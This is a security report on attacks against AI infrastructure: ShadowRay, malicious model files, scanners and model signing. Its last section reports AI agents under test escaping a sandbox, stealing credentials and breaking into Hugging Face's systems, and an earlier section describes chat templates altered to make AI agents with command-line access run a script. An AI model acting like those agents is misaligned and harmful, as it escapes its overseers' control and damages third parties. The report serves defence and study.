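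The attackers mostly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. They also opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine that let an attacker run commands on it. The job history on some clusters showed that the attackers had copied password hashes. The machines held keys to databases, cloud services, payment systems and OpenAI accounts. Some held Hugging Face keys, which an attacker could have used to replace a company's published models with altered ones. Oligo showed that these secrets were exposed, but not that the attackers used all of them or stole a model.

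Ordinary malware scanning offered little help. One of the attackers' scripts evaded all 59 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many companies' antivirus products.

### The campaign reported in November 2025

Oligo's second report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes a new group that exploited the same weakness, possibly from September 2024. The attackers sent many Ray servers a small job that told each one to contact a domain they were watching. If a server contacted the domain, it had run the job and was open to attack. The attackers then used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in the cluster, and used the captured clusters to search for more.

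To avoid notice, the attackers ran their software on only about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors and gave its programs the names of ordinary system processes. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the AI chips as idle while a hidden mining program was using them. A separate measurement from the chips or the power supply could have revealed the mining.

One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the attackers could access a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They also stole database credentials and used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen companies' own models too, but do not report a confirmed case of model theft.

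Removing the attackers' accounts had little effect. GitLab, which hosted their code, deleted their account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account within two hours.

### How many servers were exposed

The published counts differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Date | Count | Source | What it measures |
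|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "Thousands" of servers, "hundreds" of clusters | Oligo Security | Compromised systems |
| 28 March 2024 | 315 hosts | Censys | Dashboards visible from the internet |
| November 2025 | More than 230,000 servers | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Servers visible from the internet |

Oligo's two figures could both be right, because one cluster contains many machines. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported a lower count in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), possibly because a cluster often exposes only one dashboard, or because some operators had closed theirs after Oligo's report.

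The 2025 figure of 230,000 counts exposed servers, not servers that attackers controlled. Lumelsky and Elbaz credit their charts to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and acknowledge that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They also call the growth since 2024 tenfold, although an increase from "a few thousand" to 230,000 would be considerably larger. The number of exposed servers probably rose a great deal, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

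### Why scanners missed a "disputed" vulnerability

In late 2023, researchers told Anyscale about five vulnerabilities. The company fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was the lack of any check on who submits a job. It had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, and an entry can be marked as disputed without a decision on who is right.

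Many scanners compare a company's installed packages with a vulnerability database. According to Oligo, many of these scanners ignored disputed entries, and Google's open-source vulnerability database did not contain this one. A security team could therefore scan an exposed cluster and get a clean result.

Version numbers were also a poor guide to the danger, because the same version of Ray could be safe behind a firewall and exposed on a public address, and no fixed version existed. A scanner that tries to reach the dashboard over the network is more informative. Tenable released a network check, *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), on 19 April 2024, more than seven months after attackers began exploiting the weakness.

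The main databases now include the vulnerability, but their entries can still be misleading. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) listed every version up to 2.49.2 as affected. Ray had no authentication until version 2.52.0, so a scanner that relied on this range would miss the vulnerable versions in between.

### The maker's argument and its later changes

Anyscale called Ray's lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*. Ray is designed to run the code people send it, so the company considered this intended behavior and left operators to control access. It planned to add authentication later, but expected the work to be complex and thought it might break existing programs. Anyscale's hosted service already had authentication.

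The argument is reasonable as a definition of a bug, since a properly configured firewall would have blocked these attacks, but it is much weaker as a way to protect users. Oligo spoke to industry experts who did not know the dashboard had a Jobs API and so could hardly have protected it.

After Oligo's first report, Anyscale released a tool that lists the ports Ray is using and has an outside server try to connect to them. The tool can miss an exposed cluster if a firewall forwards traffic from a different outside port. It can also raise a false alarm because it does not check which program is listening or whether that program requires a password.

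Ray gained built-in authentication three days after the second report, but users had to switch it on. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, explains that every request must then carry a token, a secret that all the machines in a cluster share. Within a week, GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) recorded the insecure default itself as a vulnerability.

According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Operators of remote clusters on versions before 2.61 have to turn it on themselves. The token never expires, and anyone watching an unencrypted connection can read it. The documentation still advises operators to keep clusters on a controlled network and to treat the token as an additional layer of security.

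Even a private network may not be enough to protect Ray. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* describes another flaw, which affects developers who run Ray on their own computers. A malicious website makes a developer's browser send requests to Ray, so the attack comes from inside the trusted network. Ray version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting it and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

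Anyscale advised users to look for old copies of Ray in lock files, long-lived notebook environments and the images they use to build new machines. Lock files pin software to specific versions, which keeps out malicious new versions but can also leave a vulnerable old one in place.

### How an observation becomes protection

Security teams often describe threat intelligence as a cycle, in which what one organisation sees changes how others protect themselves. In the Ray case, the steps were roughly these:

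1. **Observation.** Oligo's researchers found commands in the job histories of exposed clusters that no legitimate user would have run.
2. **Analysis.** They decoded one job and found that it looked up an address at a free testing service, which told the attackers where the job had run. Internet records then linked another address to activity in September 2023.
3. **Catalogue entry.** MITRE, an American non-profit, added ShadowRay to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Contributors from the Japanese company NEC helped with an entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer attacks, as MITRE's *ShadowRay* records.
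4. **Warning.** Oligo contacted victims directly. In 2025, Austria's national response team passed on news of the second campaign within about a day, in CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2025).
5. **Search of past logs.** A Ray operator who reads the warning looks for unfamiliar jobs, lookups of the testing service and connections to cryptocurrency services.
6. **Detection rule.** The operator sets an alarm for the same behaviour in future. Cloudflare's *Cyber Briefing* (2025) advised companies to inspect traffic to the Jobs API and block requests without authentication.
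7. **Changed configuration.** The operator closes the port to the internet and turns on authentication. Red Hat went further and built network isolation for Ray into its AI platform, so its customers do not have to design it themselves.

Closing the port does not remove an intruder who is already inside or revoke the keys they copied, so the operator should also search past logs, a step that is easy to skip. The logs need to go back far enough, and a temporary cluster may lose its job history when it shuts down, so the operator should copy that history to another system.

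Oligo's two reports show why a warning should include techniques as well as indicators. None of the four internet addresses in the 2024 list is among the 13 in the 2025 list, and the file hashes are different too. The only domain in both lists belongs to the free testing service. Blocking everything on the first list would have done little to prepare a company for the second campaign, but requiring authentication for every job would have stopped the initial attack both times.

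### A detection rule and how it misfires

An operator could use the following rule to detect either campaign:

*Raise an alarm if a Ray job comes from a machine that is not on the list of approved senders and, within ten minutes, any process the job started opens a command shell, runs a download program or contacts a domain that no approved job has contacted in the past 30 days.*

The rule combines two conditions because each one alone would produce too many alerts. Suppose researchers submit 2,000 legitimate jobs a day, of which one in 50 comes from an unlisted machine and a quarter do one of the suspicious things. The first condition alone would raise 40 false alarms a day and the second 500. If the two conditions are unrelated, the combined rule would raise ten, which a small team can check.

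A researcher who works from a hotel and downloads a new dataset would set off the alarm. A new server that nobody had added to the list would also set it off. The team could reduce these false alarms by identifying senders by account rather than network address, but that requires authentication.

The rule would miss an attacker who waits eleven minutes or submits the job from an approved machine. The browser attack on developers would get past it because the request comes from the developer's own computer. The rule also fails if all traffic passes through a gateway that hides the original sender, or if the software monitors only the machine that received the job. In 2025, the attackers used Ray's scheduler to start their code on the other machines, so the monitoring has to follow a job across the whole cluster.

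A block on outbound traffic, like the one Anthropic introduced on its clusters in 2026, would limit the damage from such misses.

### What ATLAS contains

MITRE and Microsoft released the first version of the catalogue in 2020 with other companies and the University of Toronto, and renamed it ATLAS in 2021, according to Law, an academic at the University of South Australia. It follows the structure of ATT&CK. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a particular stage, such as gaining access to a model or moving data out, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal. Case studies break an attack into steps and link each step to a technique.

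This structure lets defenders compare attacks that look unrelated. A company that has never used Ray can learn from the ShadowRay case if it runs other software that accepts jobs without checking who sent them.

The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) reached version 2026.07. ShadowRay is case 23, and PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, an outside copy of the entry, lists seven steps and seven techniques. Outside organisations can submit cases, as the security company Trend Micro did with case 28, which describes an attack on AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers. Judging by these case numbers, the catalogue probably holds dozens of cases.

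CIRCL, an incident response centre in Luxembourg, hosts a machine-readable version of the ATLAS techniques for MISP, an open-source platform where organisations exchange threat intelligence. An analyst can tag a report with a technique's number so that others can search for all reports with that number, even if the attackers used different tools and addresses.

### CISA's playbook and a centre for AI

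An ATLAS case usually appears long after an attack, so defenders also need a faster way to share what they know. In January 2025, CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how AI companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities and how CISA can pass that information to others. It includes checklists of what to report. The playbook came out of two exercises in 2024 in which government agencies and companies rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system.

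The playbook does not require anyone to report attacks, and its checklist helps only those who know about an attack and are willing to discuss it. The Ray case suggests why these limits matter. TechTarget reported in 2024 that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation, although Oligo was finding hundreds of compromised clusters. The victims either had not noticed or had not told Anyscale, the company best placed to warn other users.

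Several American industries, including banking, have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) that collects members' reports and circulates warnings. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such a centre could combine reports that mean little separately. For example, one company may see an unexplained job and another an unfamiliar domain, and only someone with both reports can tell that they belong to the same campaign. AI companies already exchange information about matters such as fraudulent accounts, and the centre could complement those arrangements.

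### Indicators for altered models

Oligo's indicator lists contain addresses, file names, hashes and cryptocurrency accounts, much like the lists for any other computer attack, and no entry describes a model. If someone alters or steals a model, defenders may need indicators based on the model itself.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose starting with exact matches, such as the hash of a known malicious file or the name of the repository that held it. If there is no exact match, software could look for similar models. One method, borrowed from malware research, is fuzzy hashing, which produces a short code that changes only slightly when a file changes slightly, so two versions of a file can still match.

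Deep hashing uses a model's features rather than its whole file. Software first extracts information about the weights, the design or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A neural network then turns this information into a short string of ones and zeros. Similar models should get similar strings, so the number of positions in which two strings differ indicates how different the models are.

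In a hypothetical example, each string has 64 positions, and a defender treats two models as related if at most eight differ. If every position were an independent coin toss, unrelated models would match in about three of every ten billion comparisons. But many models on a hub are adapted from the same few popular ones, so a backdoored version of a popular model could closely match thousands of harmless versions. The defender would learn which family the model belongs to, but not whether it is dangerous.

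Similarity measures therefore seem more promising for finding stolen models than poisoned ones. A developer that suspects theft wants to know whether another model was derived from its own, while someone looking for a backdoor has to find a difference that may be very small. However, a thief can retrain or compress the weights, and it is unclear how much of this a given measure can tolerate.

Krawczyk and colleagues support these methods mostly with evidence from malware and general data retrieval. They also found few documented cases of malicious models, so researchers would have little real material for testing a detector. Exact hashes are reliable but easy to evade, and the similarity measures that would in principle be harder to evade are still unproven for this purpose.

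### Why the public record is thin

Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about attacks. A report could reveal confidential information, become evidence in a customer's lawsuit or prompt a regulator to investigate. Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some of these risks when they share threat information. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it temporarily that November, so lawyers had good reason to doubt that the protection would last.

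The large databases also contain fewer attacks than their size suggests. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. These include harms that were not security breaches, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. A study they cite found only 89 real-world attack scenarios in that database and ATLAS combined.

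A count of attacks may include some that never harmed anyone, because ATLAS draws on academic research and authorised tests as well as real intrusions. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* describes a test in which Microsoft's own team repeatedly altered an image to make a model misclassify it. That entry is labelled "Exercise", while ShadowRay is labelled "Incident". Research attacks belong in the catalogue because they can give defenders early warning, but a count that combines both kinds partly reflects what researchers like to study.

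This may affect the analysis of 500 attacks that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. That analysis used a dataset named after ATLAS and included relatively few attacks on deployment. The Ray attackers exploited a weakness in deployment and did not need to know anything about the models on the machines they took over. A developer that divided its security budget according to the analysis could spend too little on closing open ports.

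## Malicious model files, safe formats and signatures

The Ray attackers needed a publicly reachable port. A malicious model file gets behind the firewall more easily because a developer downloads it and opens it there. The danger depends largely on the file's format.

### Why loading a file can run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into bytes, which another program later uses to rebuild them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out in order. Some instructions create a simple value, such as a number, while others fetch a function by name and call it. Researchers like pickle because it can save almost anything, including parts of a model they designed themselves.

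A pickle file can call Python functions, such as one that arranges numbers into a table, and an attacker can use this to run commands on the computer. Python makes these calls while loading the file, with the permissions of whoever loads it and before anyone uses the model. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. PyTorch's usual save format is essentially a compressed pickle file. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), attackers can also plant code in several other formats, including H5 and NumPy's.

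Since version 2.6, PyTorch has defaulted to a restricted loader that calls only functions on a short approved list. But some legitimate models need other functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4 per cent) contained a model that the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their users' models will load.

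PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, builds an approved list for each library from the library's source code. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded about 80 per cent of the 252 harmless ones. That is better than the restricted loader, but users will still be tempted to turn the tool off if one harmless model in five won't load.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

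Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with the name, shape and number type of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to name a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. To run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader, whereas with pickle the attacker can use a normal feature of the format.

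Developers still use pickle partly because of this restriction. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) notes that safetensors may be unable to store a model's custom objects, and that developers sometimes need pickle for compatibility with older software.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models existed only as pickle. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3 per cent. Both studies defined popular as at least about 1,000 downloads a month. Because the second study left out older repositories, its lower figure doesn't show that old pickle files have been removed, but it suggests that most people who publish new models now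 choose other formats. The new models that still use pickle include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, one of which has 7.2 million downloads a month.

A developer who accepts only safetensors files is still exposed to other attacks. An attacker can change the weights and still produce a valid file, and a backdoor learned from poisoned data is stored in the weights like anything else the model learned. Safetensors also doesn't check the scripts and settings in a repository. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to show how an attacker could compromise the process of converting pickle files to safetensors.

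### What people have found on Hugging Face

In early 2024, researchers at the security firm JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when a user loaded them. According to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), Hugging Face had detected none of them. Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but one, called goober2, tried to open a reverse shell on the user's machine. It may also have come from security researchers, since it apparently originated on a South Korean research network.

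A year later, the security firm ReversingLabs found two more models that opened reverse shells. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that they had apparently been online for more than eight months. Their pickle files were deliberately broken at a point after the malicious instructions. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, reported an error at the break but missed the malicious instructions before it. Python works through a file in order, so it would have run those instructions before reaching the break. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

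More recent attackers have placed malicious code outside pickle files. In May 2026, someone copied the description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text, and published a counterfeit under the name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces the attack to a script that came with the model, along with instructions to run it. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

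The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the model look trustworthy, so the figures are a poor guide to how many people ran the script. The script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch to different malware without changing the repository. A scan of the repository would not have found the program that did the stealing.

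A case from November 2026 involved GGUF, a popular format for running compressed language models on personal computers. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data rather than instructions. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads. In two of them, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights, in a part that the software running the model never reads.

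That program could not start by itself, so the attackers also altered the chat template, which determines how the software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. The new template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if the user ran it. The program stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and took pictures through the webcam. In the other three repositories, the attackers used the template to try to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script themselves.

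黃浩晉's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong site HK01, adds that the attackers first published the models without the harmful template, then changed the template on 26 November, after people had started to trust the models. It also warns that safetensors models rely on separate settings files, so the same trick could work on them. Pillar Security, which has studied such templates, notes that anyone who reads one can find the added instructions. However, few people think of a template as code worth reading.

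Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it covers only the kinds of attack that Düzgün looked for. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from what each counted. Protect AI, which sells scanning software, included files that merely looked suspicious, as many harmless files do.

### How often scanners are wrong

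A scanner reads a pickle file without running it and looks for dangerous functions. Scanners use a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. All of them have trouble with functions that appear in both harmless and malicious files. For example, many versions of Ultralytics' YOLO use a general-purpose Python function that an attacker could also use.

Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Hugging Face had labelled another 2,998 files "caution", about a third of the files with a scan result, and users who see warnings that often will soon stop reading them.

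The researchers then tested three widely used scanners and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
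| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

DITTO works out what a file would do and then uses a language model to judge whether this looks like normal loading. The result depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, which includes two attacks they invented, so DITTO needs an independent trial before anyone relies on the last row.

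Even a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for each real one, and PickleScan about 2,870.

*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, tested scanners on 135 labelled groups of artificial samples. ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it gave one for only 49.6 per cent of the groups. It did not finish analysing 48 of the 70 malicious groups. A developer who treated an unfinished scan as "no problem found" would have let all 48 through.

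The other two scanners caught those 48, but one of them, ModelAudit, also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit caught nothing more and removed none of the false alarms, so a second scanner helps less than the 48 extra detections suggest. Lan and colleagues note that the flagged samples did contain features that could run code, so a cautious developer might want the warning anyway. They tested artificial files, and the rates for ordinary downloads will differ.

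Different scanners can also miss the same files. Qin and colleagues tried seven files packed in ways that PyTorch and similar software can open but scanners are not designed to handle, and all three older scanners failed to read them. This seems to have happened outside the laboratory too. In March 2026, a security blogger reported that every scanner on Hugging Face had missed a fake version of the Qwen2 model because of its packaging, although nobody else appears to have confirmed the account.

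### Signing a model

A scanner checks a file for malicious content, while a signature lets users verify that the file is the one its publisher released. Google (2025) explains that this verification matters for AI in particular because the teams that train a model, adapt it and build it into a product pass it along through hubs and are often at different companies. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, notes that nothing on a hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

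Signing usually works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings and the tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
3. The publisher signs the manifest. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the publisher proves its identity by logging in and uses a key that is valid for only a few minutes. A publisher can also use its own long-term key.
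4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which people can add entries but from which they cannot remove them.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher. It then recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.

Suppose a company keeps a signed model as four files, and an intruder gains write access to the storage. The intruder changes some of the numbers in the second weight file to add a backdoor. The file is still valid safetensors and is exactly as large as before, and a scanner finds nothing because it contains only numbers. The company's server then verifies the model before loading it. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

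| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash recomputed by the server |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1f… | 4b1f… |
| tokenizer.json | c07a… | c07a… |
| weights-1.safetensors | 91de… | 91de… |
| weights-2.safetensors | 7c3e… | e85b… |

The last pair differs, so the server refuses to load the model, and staff know which file to investigate. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the new manifest with another key, a server that accepts any valid signature would load the altered model. To block this attack, the server has to check that the signature came from the right publisher.

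The intruder could also delete the signature, hoping the server will treat the model as one that was never signed. The company therefore has to reject unsigned models as well as models with invalid signatures. It should also verify the copy that the server is about to load, because an intruder could change the file after an earlier check.

An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can give the altered model a valid signature, and every check will succeed. The public log will then contain a signature that the publisher did not make. The publisher can discover the takeover from that entry, but only if someone reads the log.

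### What a signature does not show

A valid signature shows that a particular publisher signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model. Build provenance for software packages has the same limit, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

The people behind Open-OSS could also have signed their counterfeit. The signature would have named Open-OSS instead of OpenAI, which helps only users who notice the difference. Signing would have been more useful against the chat templates in November, provided users had recorded the hashes of the version they first tested. The changed template would not have matched those hashes, even if the attackers had signed it again.

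Signatures are most valuable when users have reason to distrust the site that stored a file. If someone breaks into a model hub, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, users can still verify a signed model because the check does not depend on the hub's security.

### Who signs models

In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who work for Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, presented a common format for these signatures in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

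OpenSSF says it has also integrated the specification into Kaggle, Google's hub, though it describes part of that work as an experiment in making signing easier for publishers. The signing library's developers designed it so that hubs such as Hugging Face could also build it in, but the announcements of adoption cover only NGC and Kaggle. Publishers on Hugging Face, the largest public hub, can sign their models themselves and upload the signature with the files. Until most of them do, a developer who refuses every unsigned model will be unable to use many of the models there.

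A company can avoid this problem inside its own systems by inspecting an outside model once, signing the approved copy with its own key and letting its servers load nothing else. The signature then shows that the company approved those exact files, whoever made them.

### Loading a model in layers

A developer who wants to use a model from a hub could combine these controls as follows:

1. Accept only safetensors or another format that stores data, and treat any scripts in the repository as untrusted software. This would have kept out the pickle files of 2024 and 2025. The script in the Open-OSS repository would have needed a review before anyone ran it.
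2. Scan everything, including the chat template and any data after the end of the weights. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, does this for GGUF files. If a scanner can't read a file, reject the file.
3. Check the signature against the publisher's name, obtained from the publisher's own website rather than from the repository. If there is no signature, record the hashes of this exact version and do not accept later changes automatically.
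4. Load the model for the first time on an isolated machine with no access keys and no outgoing connections. Code that gets past the first three steps can still run there, but it has nothing to steal and nowhere to send it.
5. Test the model's behaviour on that machine. In the November case, a single ordinary question would have been enough to reveal the strange command at the start of the answer, but only if the tester used the version with the altered template.

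The first four steps deal with code and tampering, so only the last can catch weights that the publisher poisoned, and it will probably miss a well-hidden trigger. Developers also have to test the exact file they will deploy. Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full size but misbehaves once someone compresses it to GGUF. A developer who tests only the original and then compresses it has not tested the model they will deploy, and the publisher's signature does not cover the compressed files.

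## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing used uploaded datasets to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and from there got into its internal systems. Unlike a developer, who can refuse to open a suspicious file, a model hub has to process what its users upload.

### How a test became an intrusion

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal server, and they escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server.

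The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the package server. An alarm goes off at OpenAI, but staff let the test continue. |
| 4–7 July | The server fails. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the server and resumes its cyber tests. |
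| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and find 14 Hugging Face user tokens that someone had left in a public dataset. |
| 11 July | At 04:38, agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07, they run their first command there. |
| 12 July | Agents enter the company's private network and copy private data. |
| 13 July | Agents download source code. Hugging Face cuts them off, and the last recorded action is at 14:14. |
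| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified automated attacker. |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to its own agents, and the two companies connect their investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. |

In a timeline published on 27 July, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions from 9 July onwards. The agents performed 7,677 of them on 11 July, or more than five a minute. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent two and a half of those days inside its systems.

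### What the agents reached

According to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with the test. They also read some records of searches on the dataset service.

The agents got much further into the company than the five datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

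The agents also read an internal database behind the dataset service. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they did not change it and that network records rule out bulk copying. A list of permitted connections kept them out of what seems to be a different database. The agents may therefore still have read production data, even though Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* reports that such a list stopped access to the production database.

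Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages matched their expected hashes. The agents did obtain permission to change source code. OpenAI reports that they proposed a change to a private repository, which started an automated build that sent a signal out over the network, but nobody merged the change. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) describes a rule that blocked a malicious build script. The accounts may differ because the agents tried more than once. There is good evidence that no altered software reached users, but it does not rule out that unauthorised code ran in the build system.

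### The layers at Hugging Face

| Layer | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on uploaded datasets | Failed | Two flaws let a dataset read a server's files or run code on it |
| Block on jobs fetching their machine's cloud credentials | Absent | Hugging Face added it afterwards |
| Separation between clusters | Failed | One shared account had administrator rights on several clusters by mistake |
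| Separate storage for signing keys | Absent | Agents found a key and used it to make their own valid access tokens |
| Private network | Failed | Agents joined it with a stolen key |
| Access rules on credential stores | Delayed the attack | The rules denied 84 operations, but agents still read one object containing 136 keys |
| List of permitted database connections | Held | It blocked a connection to a managed database |
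| Controls on software releases | Held | No altered package or container image reached users |
| Monitoring | Revealed the attack | Several systems raised signals, but staff did not connect them early enough |

Several of these layers failed together because Hugging Face kept their keys in one place. Once the agents had taken over a server, they could read secrets that included the key to the private network, the key for signing tokens and a key to the source code.

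noze argues that three ordinary configuration mistakes, including the shared administrator account, did more damage than any zero-day. That seems right for this half of the attack. The flaws in dataset processing gave the agents a foothold on servers that handled uploaded datasets. The agents became dangerous to the rest of the company because of what those servers could read.

### How Hugging Face noticed and responded

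Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that deserve attention. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), connections between several such alerts revealed the break-in. According to noze's summary of the later, more critical timeline, the monitoring tools had noticed parts of the attack, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts, so the company did not see the attack's full extent while it was under way.

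The weekend timing probably slowed the response. The agents first read secrets early on a Saturday and were still active on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an automated attacker was responsible, but not which model was involved or who was running it. It had seen thousands of small actions from many short-lived machines, and a control channel that kept moving between public services. The attacker's tools looked like software for security research.

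A list of known malicious domains would have done little to block the control channel, because the agents exchanged commands and results through text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. Allowing servers to contact only the addresses they need would have worked better, although a server that processes Hugging Face datasets has to reach Hugging Face.

The company closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

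Before staff could revoke the stolen credentials, they had to find out which ones the agents had taken. The agents had compressed and scrambled their messages. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the scrambling key. Stopping at the simple search could have left most of the stolen credentials working.

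Credentials also helped identify the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its logs. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

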